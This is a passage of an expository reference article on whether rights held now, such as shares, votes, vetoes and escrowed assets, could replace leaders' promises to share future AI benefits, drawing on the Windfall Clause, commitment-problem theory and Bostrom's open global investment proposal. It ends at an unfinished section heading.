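# Ownership and control rights held now in place of promises to share future AI benefits

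## Promises to share the gains from AI, and the rights that could replace them

Companies and governments leading the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often promise that everyone will share in the gains. Most of those gains, such as profits from automated work, new medicines, and economic and military strength, lie in the future. A party that is far enough ahead when they arrive may have little reason to share them. Some proposals would therefore give other people and states present claims, which are rights they hold now, such as a vote, ownership of company shares or computer chips, or control of a cryptographic key.

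Here, a frontier developer is a company or project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do now. The leader is the state or company that is ahead in AI and whose good faith is in question. A claim-holder is a state, fund or person with a right against the leader or its project. The host state is the state that has legal and police power over the developer's headquarters and main assets. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States.

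### What the leaders have promised

The best-known corporate promise comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle and commits the company to use any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest). The charter doesn't specify how much will be shared, when or with whom, and no particular person or body is responsible for suing if the company falls short.

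OpenAI has also changed the wording of its promise. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the organisation wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its current mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and it doesn't mention even distribution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would resist the concentration of power and wanted "universal prosperity", for which governments "may need to consider new economic models". He added that OpenAI would be open about when and why its operating principles change. The promise is so loose that it would be hard to break, and OpenAI can rewrite it.

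The Windfall Clause is a more exact proposal. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI firms commit to donating a large part of any extreme profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The full version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), set the threshold for a windfall at roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

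| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Portion the firm gives away | Owed on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 (profit does not reach this slice) |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world product that year and would have owed nothing.

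Firms were supposed to sign because the promise would cost them little in expectation. The 2019 paper gives the example of a firm with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion every year after that. Discounted at about 10% a year, the promise had an expected cost of roughly $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. That cost rises as the technology gets closer. If the chance were 50% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be fifty times higher, at more than $32 billion, and a shorter wait would raise it further. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear view of a windfall would be less willing to sign.

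The firm would make the contract with "distributors", the organisations that receive the money and spend it for the common good, and they would have the right to enforce the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would bind the firm under American law, either as an ordinary contract (if the distributors take on duties in return) or under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that makes some one-sided promises binding because other people predictably rely on them. A worker who loses a job to automation would have no claim on the firm. At most, under one design option, individuals could go to court over how the managers spend the money.

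A developer may still gain by breaking a binding promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, compares the developer's two options on the eve of a windfall. It can pay, say, 10% of its profits above the threshold for certain, or breach the contract and risk a court making it pay that much or less, plus legal fees. Breach is cheaper unless the developer is almost sure to lose in court. That outcome is far from certain, because English courts disregard losses that rest on "remote speculation", and a judge might well view a claim to a share of world output that way until the windfall happens. A court also will not order the developer to carry out the contract if that means breaking another one with a buyer who acquired the technology in good faith.

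The people who worked hardest on the promise were already proposing to support it with a property right. The student suggests writing the clause in shares instead of cash. Damages can replace cash, but the claimant could not buy a special class of share anywhere else, so a court is more likely to order the firm to deliver it. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that the rule of law might not hold against a firm that would be among the most powerful actors in the world by the time it owed anything, and one of the safeguards they listed was an ownership stake for the distributors.

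No frontier developer appears to have signed. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) found only one company in the AI supply chain, OpenAI, whose structure had ever required it to pay out profits above a threshold. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at one hundred times the investment for the first round, and directed anything beyond the cap to its nonprofit parent. The survey cited reports that OpenAI planned to leave this model to attract investors. OpenAI completed a restructuring in late October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change.

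*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, 2021) models a race between firms. In the model, firms join the clause more often when the competition is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. Real developers have not signed, which is somewhat at odds with these results. Even if they had, staying signed up during a race would not show that they would pay after winning it.

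Governments also offer to share AI's benefits. China's Global AI Governance Initiative has "shared benefits" among its three fundamental principles, and the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for any effort to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. They find that it is motivated by growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to shape the AI it depends on), and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. Those states could share the inputs to AI (such as chips, data and training for engineers), access to finished systems, or the money AI generates. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility, and access to systems is the easiest to cut off.

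Some of this may prove unnecessary, because ordinary trade could spread many of the benefits without any agreement. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and prices for AI services have fallen steeply. But trade would not spread the profits or any say over the most capable systems. For those, the record of comparable promises is poor. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD members exceeded it in 2023. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points to global health, where poorer countries give researchers access to genetic resources but usually fail to get the resulting products in exchange. Dennis and colleagues add that a leader that breaks a promise can leave the recipient worse off than if no help had been offered, because the recipient will have planned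 around it.

### Why a secure share could be worth more than a gamble

The best-known self-interested case for sharing comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Drexler made the common assumption that people value resources roughly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth about as much as the last. Suppose two parties hold equal amounts today and can either split future growth evenly or fight over it, with the loser keeping what it already has. If the total grows by 50%, an even split leaves each party with 1.5 times its present holding, while winning the fight leaves it with 2 times. On the logarithmic scale, a party should fight only if its chance of winning is above 58%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the split gives each party 1,000 times its present holding and winning gives 1,999 times, so a party should fight only if its chance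 is above 91%, even before subtracting the damage from the fight. Drexler concluded that trying to grab everything has a negative expected value once the risk of conflict is counted.

Drexler described limits to the argument in a later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A thousandfold expansion cannot give everyone higher status than everyone else, and some people want power over others for its own sake. He left security mostly for other work, but maintained that stable defence is possible between parties with unequal resources.

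The 91% figure also assumes that the peaceful share will definitely arrive. If a party thinks there is only an even chance that the other side will honour the split, the split is worth half as much to it, and fighting becomes attractive when its chance of winning is about 45%. Abundance makes a modest share valuable but doesn't make it secure. Even on Drexler's assumptions, a leader who is certain to win gives up a little by sharing. This causes the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

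### What a right can contain

A promise to share the gains from AI could be replaced by several different rights. Ownership includes the rights to receive income, vote, veto decisions, sell, and physically possess the asset, and these can be held separately.

Shares are equity, meaning part-ownership of a company, usually with a right to profits and sometimes with votes. Suppose a small AI company has 100 shares. The founders hold 20 that carry ten votes each, and investors hold the other 80, with one vote each. If the company pays out $1 million in profit, every share receives $10,000, so the founders get 20% of the money. They also cast 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. A foreign fund that owns ten of the one-vote shares receives $100,000 but has less than 4% of the votes, which gives it almost no influence over the company.

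The fund could also bargain for a veto, written into the company's rules, over moving the business abroad. This is a control right, meaning a right to take, block or be consulted on a decision, separate from any right to income. A single share can carry a veto. If the fund can also sell its stake and finds a buyer today, it can turn the gains it expects in the 2030s into cash now and pass the risk of a broken promise to the buyer. A fund whose rules forbid it to sell has to wait for those gains and bear the risk itself.

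Now suppose the founders owe the fund ten more shares if yearly profit ever passes $5 million. They could simply promise the shares, or they could place them in escrow with a bank, which would release them to the fund once an auditor confirmed the profit. With escrow, the founders couldn't change their minds later, but the fund would depend on the bank and on any government that can give the bank orders.

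Shares, votes and vetoes are entries in records, and they work because courts and officials act on those records. A state that has advanced chips on its own territory, by contrast, can use them without going through a foreign court. But having chips does not guarantee operational control, which is the practical ability to train, direct, copy or stop an AI system. The owner of the chips may not have the model that runs on them, and a majority shareholder may not have the passwords to the company's systems.

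Present rights also cost more than promises. O'Keefe and colleagues compared their clause with a fund that would immediately buy shares in AI companies and pass the dividends and votes to the public. Such a fund would get companies used to sharing before the stakes became enormous. But companies have more reason to resist an obligation that starts today, because it is far more likely to cost them something than one that starts only after a windfall. Their clause would cost companies less but also give outsiders less. It would distribute profit without changing who controls the AI, and even the version that pays in shares would use non-voting ones.

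### Benefits, power and the people who might hold claims

Diplomatic proposals draw the same line between income and control. Benefit sharing, in the narrow sense, gives a recipient something valuable from AI, such as aid money or monitored access to a model over the internet, without much changing the balance of power between recipient and provider. Power sharing shifts that balance by making the provider less able to get its way. A state shares power when it gives the recipient the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), offensive weapons, or a veto over what its developers may train and release.

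A financial benefit that is both very large and irrevocable can transfer power, even if no weapons or votes change hands. If the leader can cancel a yearly grant, the recipient has reason to avoid offending it. A permanent income worth several percent of the leader's economy would let the recipient buy chips, hire engineers, equip an army and vote as it liked at the United Nations, and the leader could no longer threaten to stop the payments. The size and permanence that make a present claim worth having also make a leader reluctant to grant it.

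How much power a claim must give its holder depends on who the holder is. A rival state, such as China if the United States is ahead, has the most to lose and the most to trade. The leading state may want the rival to halt its own AI programme, which is the rival's main insurance against betrayal. Dividends are a poor replacement for that insurance, so the rival will probably want something that still works if relations collapse. If it does not get that, it can refuse the deal or threaten sabotage.

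Poorer countries want income, and many also want some independence from foreign technology, but most have little bargaining power because the AI leader does not need their consent to go ahead. Wiaterek and Snoeij look for bargaining power in markets and supply chains, and point to India as an example because it was then OpenAI's second-largest market, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

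Ordinary citizens of the host state can vote, sue the company and tax it through their government, and a public fund could hold shares on their behalf. Citizens of other countries have to rely on their own governments, which may have no way to tax a foreign developer. O'Keefe and colleagues counted international reach as a main advantage of their clause over national taxes, because a tax on windfall profits would mostly benefit the people of the country that collected it. They left open whether the clause or a tax was better overall.

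## Why a promise weakens as the leader pulls ahead

Much of the theory of the commitment problem comes from research on war, where two governments often want the same bargain but have nobody to enforce it.

### Bargains without an enforcer

War is expensive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide the prize according to those odds without fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so each misjudges what the other will accept. Another is the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly.

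Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may not be able to keep a truce, even though it would suit them both. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because someone who is cheated can retaliate next time, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't.

The closest parallel to AI is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose its rival is about to become much stronger. The rival would like to promise not to use that strength to demand more, since a believable promise would remove the reason to attack it now. But once it is strong, it will be able to get better terms and will ask for them. The declining state may therefore attack early, even if it never expects to be attacked itself, because, on Fearon's account, it fears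 the peace it will have to accept. He sees some of this in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise wasn't worth making because it was so plainly unenforceable. He thinks this fear made Berlin readier to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a general condition. Two parties divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. They discount the future by a factor δ (if δ is 0.9, a benefit one period away is worth 90% of the same benefit today), so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). At time t, party 1 could secure M₁(t) by force and party 2 could secure M₂(t), although using force destroys part of the total. Party 1 is growing stronger. To keep party 2 from fighting now, it must offer at least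 M₂(t). It can hand over all of today's benefits, but it can't credibly promise away the whole future, because from the next period on it can take M₁(t+1) by force and will never settle for less. Its best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), party 2 fights. Rearranged, the condition for failure is:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could take by force. Bargaining fails when the shift exceeds the surplus.

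For example, let δ be 0.9, so that B is 10, and suppose that war would destroy 20% of the total. Party 1 has a 30% chance of winning today, so it could expect 2.4 from fighting and party 2 could expect 5.6. If party 1's chance will rise to 50% next period, it can credibly offer up to 6.4, and party 2 accepts. If its chance will rise to 80%, it can credibly offer only 4.24, even by giving up everything it has today, and party 2 does better by fighting. When both parties are very patient and war would destroy 20% of the total, Powell's condition implies that party 1 can't credibly offer enough to prevent war if its chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points in one period.

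The condition also helps explain who receives an offer. Party 2 receives one because it can do damage now, as a rival great power could. A poor country that could secure nothing by force has an M₂ of zero, so the inequality can never hold, and the leader doesn't need to offer that country anything to avoid a war.

Fearon noticed that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. This possible remedy is an early form of the case for present claims. He reads the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make offsetting gains, as an example.

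But handing over a source of power can create the same problem in reverse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. A leader in AI might likewise worry about giving a rival advanced chips. Fearon adds that such disputes lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. The leader could transfer chips a few at a time, but the weights of a frontier model are much harder to divide.

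### The vote as a substitute for a promise

The best-known historical case for replacing promises with rights comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* tries to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that is only occasionally organised enough to overthrow it. When the danger appears, the elite can redistribute some income or extend the vote. Redistribution costs the elite less, because they can stop once the danger has passed. The poor know this, and if their opportunities to revolt are rare, temporary payments won't satisfy them. With the vote, they can set the tax rate themselves, even in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

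The vote is less necessary when the poor can revolt at any time, because the elite has to keep paying and its promises are therefore believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. For AI, this suggests that a claim-holder with lasting bargaining power can accept a promise, but one who is about to lose that power needs to convert it into something durable first.

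The British record fits the theory fairly well. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, he told parliament "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The 1832 act expanded the electorate to 813,000, which still left out some 23 million people. Another reform in 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park, expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though the First World War accounts for some of that. Acemoglu and Robinson regard the threat of revolution as the main reason that poorer men got the vote, but they accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class ambitions also played a part, especially in votes for women.

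However, their model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, on the grounds that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. France doesn't fit this assumption well. After the revolution of 1848 it introduced universal male suffrage, but in 1850, a year before the coup of 1851, it disenfranchised 2.8 million men who had already held the right to vote for about two years.

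Acemoglu gave a more general reason for doubt in a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever owned what at the start. In politics, this would mean that rulers always agree to reforms that increase society's total wealth, in return for part of the gain. Acemoglu argued that such a contract needs an outside enforcer, and no outside court can bind whoever controls the state. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, used the same problem to explain why harmful institutions persist. An elite can later break a promise of reform, so the promise isn't credible.

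Some laboratory evidence supports this view. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found that groups did better when players had more opportunities to commit, even when using those opportunities meant redistributing political power. The rules of a laboratory game can make a commitment binding, but a government that makes the rules has no one above it to enforce its promises.

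This is a serious problem for present claims. A foreign fund that owns shares in an American developer relies on American courts, which apply laws that the American government can change. A share still improves on a promise in one respect, because a leader can break a promise by simply not paying, but to cancel a share it has to act openly against an existing owner, and perhaps against its own law. The vote went further by changing who governed, whereas most shares would leave the same people in charge of the host state.

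A leader also needs a reason to grant the right. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, that elites may be forced to create democracy when repression is costly enough and promises of concessions aren't credible. A leader that can ignore or suppress the claimants with little loss to itself is under no such pressure.

### How much must it cost to void a claim?

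The following test is an illustration made for this reference and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a claim entitles its holder to a share s of some total value V. The leader can either pay sV or void the claim and lose C, the total value of everything it would lose by voiding. A purely self-interested leader keeps paying only while C is at least sV.

The table works through a claim to 10%.

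| Situation | Total value (V) | Owed to the claim-holder (sV) | Cost of voiding (C) | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with a fixed penalty | 100 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| After growth, with the same penalty | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | No |
| After growth, with 20% of the assets beyond the leader's reach | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the leader can rebuild those assets for 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | No |

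The fixed penalty starts at five times the amount owed, but it no longer deters the leader from breaking its promise once V passes 500. Fines, legal costs and the loss of today's trade have the same weakness if they don't grow with the AI economy. Assets beyond the leader's reach, such as those in another country, protect the claim better because their value can grow as the economy does. If they always make up 20% of the total, a 10% claim stays protected however large the total becomes. But they deter the leader only while it needs them, and a leader with very capable AI may be able to replace them cheaply.

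The leader's beliefs matter too. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the people holding those assets would withhold them, its expected loss from voiding the claim is 800 instead of 2,000, and the claim fails the test. The test also has to include every claim that the leader could void in one act. Suppose various funds and states hold claims that add up to 40%, and a single law could cancel them all. The leader then owes 4,000 but would lose only 2,000 by cancelling, so a 10% claim that was safe by itself fails along with the others.

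On the logarithmic scale that Drexler used, going from 9,000 units to 10,000 is worth little to a very rich leader. A fixed penalty of 50 still fails on that scale, because the leader comes out ahead even after paying it. A small risk of disaster is a much stronger deterrent. On the same scale, a leader should pay the 1,000 if voiding the claim carries a chance of just over 1% of leaving it with a single unit. Claims may therefore be fairly safe while others can still do the leader catastrophic harm. They lose this protection if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner can prevail over everyone else and need not fear their response.

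Real governments are made up of many officials, who may respect property out of habit, principle or fear of their own courts, and all of this raises C. The test shows what happens when those restraints are too weak to matter.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

While the outcome of a race is uncertain, each side has a reason to insure itself against losing. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026), the researcher Moorhouse estimates the value of this insurance. In the essay's example, the United States and China both believe one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If both value resources logarithmically and the odds are even, each would accept as little as a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. An even split would give each 5,000. After each side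 receives its minimum, the remaining surplus is 98% of the total.

The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead, from about 60% of the total when that side has a 90% chance of winning to under 9% when its chance is 99%. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. When the leader's chance is 99%, it demands at least 91% of the total, and the other side would settle for 0.01%.

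Moorhouse shows that waiting reduces the surplus from a deal on average, whatever the odds are today. The odds could move towards even or away from it, but a move away shrinks the surplus by more than an equal move towards even increases it. The side that is behind has the most to gain from a quick deal, and it can offer the leader, who may prefer to hold out, a larger share to sign now.

These results depend on both sides agreeing about the odds. If each were 95% sure that it would win, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. Overconfidence could prevent a deal even while the race was close.

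Signing a promise early doesn't solve the problem of enforcing it. Once the winner holds 10,000 units and owes half of them, it takes a loss of at least 5,000 to deter it from breaking the promise. Moorhouse recognises that a party confident it could take most of the resources by defecting has a strong reason to do so, and that sanctions and a damaged reputation would no longer deter it.

One answer in the essay is for both powers to grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. Each could then punish small violations as they happened. This works only if they can observe each other's capabilities, no single betrayal is decisive and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on a similar principle by limiting defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. Moorhouse concedes that a country might build the decisive technology in secret.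 A shorter agreement, covering perhaps 20 years, would require less trust, but whichever side was stronger when it expired would get better terms, so both might race to be stronger by then.

AI might also help enforce a deal. Each power could install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal, or the two could build a joint force run by AI that is bound to uphold the terms. Other states would have to verify that these systems would act as intended, and Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that they could. Advanced AI systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and verification looks least plausible when the parties differ greatly in ability. Even a huge advantage in intelligence may not be enough, since people still mostly can't explain how the nematode *C. elegans*'s mere 302 neurons work together. Leskelä suggests that the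 parties could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to check their intentions, but it might cost more than the deals were worth. Moorhouse remains unsure whether a deal between great powers could last, but is more hopeful than not.

Companies and individuals can at least use courts, but under most common law systems they generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an escrow agent can't hold wealth that nobody has created. This favours present claims, because someone who buys a share today owns an existing asset, and any later growth in its value needs no new transfer.

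Moorhouse's other main worry is that people will make permanent decisions before they understand them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests capping how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting impartial judges void deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. A cap seems safer for a claim-holder, because a leader could try to get a judge to void an expensive deal by arguing that it was unwise.

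### AI rivalry and the risk of war

Several recent writers have applied this theory to advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. The essay calls this pre-emptive war, but in Fearon's terms most of the danger is of preventive war, because it comes from an expected shift in power.

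In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is close to the failure of the fixed penalty in the table, because sums that look enormous today may seem trivial after rapid growth driven by AI. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. New officials replace the ones who made the promise, and any official may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. A rival could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still doubt that it would last.

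A government can try to bind itself by making its promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest point out that this damage would have to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise even for an aggressive government. Otherwise, such a government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to break its word. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other states usually hold a promise-breaker to account in later dealings, but they can do this only if they still have something to bargain with. Patell and Guest instead propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its adversaries and so don't depend on the leader weighing the costs correctly.

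Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme, as rating preventive conflict highly probable, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. Patell and Guest also stress that AI may never give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because that would require making nuclear retaliation tolerable. They think credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage. It becomes more feasible under realistic uncertainty, since a rival that is unsure of the danger needs less reassurance to stay at peace. A rival that expects to catch up later, rightly or wrongly, needs the guarantee to last only until then.

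Restraint of this kind also falls far short of sharing. A leader could leave other countries' governments and territory alone and still pay those countries nothing. It might even have less need to pay, because a rival that felt safe would have less reason to threaten a war that the leader would pay to avoid.

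## Shares in frontier AI companies open to investors worldwide

Shares are the most familiar of the present claims because companies, courts and stock exchanges already handle them. The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes building on that system by having companies develop AGI and letting people, funds and governments anywhere buy into them. He released the first version in July 2025, and version 1.11, from August, added an appendix on the strength of American property law. Bostrom holds the idea tentatively and means it for the years before full superintelligence. He wants a worked-out version of something close to the status quo so that people can compare it with state-run and international projects.

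### One company or several, and who votes

The model works with several competing companies or with one. With several, the market looks much as it does today. With one, the host state helps a single firm, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, to get far ahead. The state could subsidise the firm, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that the firm can buy its competitors. A single leader could slow down for safety tests without losing its lead, while several companies would limit each other's prices and power. Bostrom takes no side. For a claim-holder, a single winner would make the shares more valuable, but its lead would also weaken promises to share future benefits. If there are several companies, an investor can hold shares in every plausible winner.

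AGI Corp might issue three classes of share, A, B and C, with equal rights to profit but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share respectively. Anyone could buy class A. The company could reserve classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and could allocate some class C shares to its founders. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to spread widely, but under this structure a large holding might carry little control. In a company with 99 class A shares and one class C share, the class C holder would receive 1% of the profit and cast 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom suggests that each country might own up to perhaps 20% of the company. In this example, a country with 20 class A shares would receive 20% of the profit but cast less than 2% of the votes.

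Other governments would have further ways to influence the company. They could regulate its products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the United States, or sue in American courts if the firm had a legal duty to a public mission and neglected it. Bostrom also mentions placing data centres abroad and giving a group of countries cryptographic keys that could halt those in the United States. Even so, *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), which compares the model with its alternatives, lists investors among those who share in the benefits and control but names only the host government and the companies' leaders as controlling the project.

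### What would stop the host state from taking the shares

In the full version of the model, the host state's leaders would pledge not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. They would repeat the pledge from time to time and, ideally, write it into laws and treaties, though Bostrom thinks informal pledges would still be better than nothing. Because shareholders already own part of the company, they don't need the developer to promise to share its profits. But they still rely on the host state's pledges, which are promises of the kind that present claims are supposed to replace.

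Bostrom also relies on self-interest. If politicians, business families and wealthy investors in many countries own shares in an AGI company, they have a personal reason to resist its nationalisation. Multinational companies use a similar tactic when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts and invite prominent local families to invest alongside them. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would need allies even more, because it would employ few people for its size and voters might blame it for mass unemployment.

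This defence works better against a seizure that hits every shareholder than against one that hits only foreigners. Suppose foreigners own 40% of AGI Corp and Congress cancels their shares. The remaining owners would then hold the whole company, so each of their shares would carry a claim to 67% more profit. They might still object, because a government that takes foreigners' property may take theirs next and other countries may retaliate. But the American elite would have a much weaker reason to defend a Chinese fund's shares than to defend its own. Rich shareholders may also fight safety rules that threaten their profits, which is a problem for a model that relies on the host government to make those rules.

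Bostrom thinks American property law gives stronger legal protection than an international agreement. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements on atomic energy that included a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop the bomb again at great expense. Even a ratified treaty loses its force in American courts if Congress later passes a law overriding it. The Fifth Amendment protects shares by requiring due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue under it.

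Bostrom also lists exceptions. In the Great Depression the government cancelled clauses that let creditors demand payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this five to four. American governments have frozen or seized foreigners' assets under wartime and emergency laws. Compensation can also come decades late. The army took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court awarded $100 million for them in 1980. The tribe has refused the money because it wants the land. A state that had bought shares to secure a place in the AI economy might likewise find late compensation a poor substitute for the shares.

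A reader on LessWrong objected that, under President Trump, the United States can't credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since foreigners still want American assets and the yield on 30-year government bonds isn't high by historical standards. He added that if investors have lost faith in other American commitments but still trust the country's property law, that is a reason to build on it. His reply is fair for ordinary investments. But unlike a bond, which is a claim to a fixed sum, a 20% stake in AGI Corp would grow in value, and the temptation to cancel it would grow too.

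Another reader pointed out that the model would be less reliable if China were the host, because its courts are less independent and the Communist Party interferes more in companies. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely rather than less desirable. But claim-holders can't choose which country takes the lead in AI, so his answer does little to reassure them.

### Would world ownership be more equal than American ownership?

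Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an AGI project that the American government owned. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For open investment he uses 0.90–0.92, his estimate for share ownership worldwide. He starts from 0.89 for all wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares.

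The arithmetic for the American project is right, but its ranking against open investment could easily change. If a fraction q of the world's people own everything, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the worldwide coefficient is 1 − q(1 − g). Suppose a fifth of the world's people own shares and the coefficient among them is 0.8. Open investment then scores 0.96, the same as the American project, and loses its advantage. If Americans' stakes in their national project were unequal too, as Bostrom thinks likely, that project's score would also rise.

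His comparison also assumes that people would own an AI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Founders, employees and early investors often keep a large part of a young company. If a few thousand of these insiders own about 53% of it, and the rest is owned as unequally as Bostrom estimates for the whole stock market (0.91), ownership of the company is as unequal as in the American project. Votes can be much more concentrated, with a coefficient above 0.99 in the example with a single class C share.

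The measure would also give a score of 0.83 to a project that China's government owned equally on behalf of every citizen, because China has about 17% of the world's people. That project would look fairer than either option, even though the score reflects very little about who would control it or receive the money.

Bostrom's stronger argument, which doesn't rely on a Gini coefficient, is that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and countries that produce 74% of world output, while open investment would formally exclude nobody. A family without savings still couldn't invest. He replies that such a family would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, and that governments, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds whose returns go to the treasury or to citizens) could buy shares on its behalf. Shareholders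 would also pay taxes in their own countries. But he concedes that the company's own taxes would go mainly to its host state, so other governments may prefer a jointly owned project exempt from American tax.

### What a stake in a rival's success does to a race

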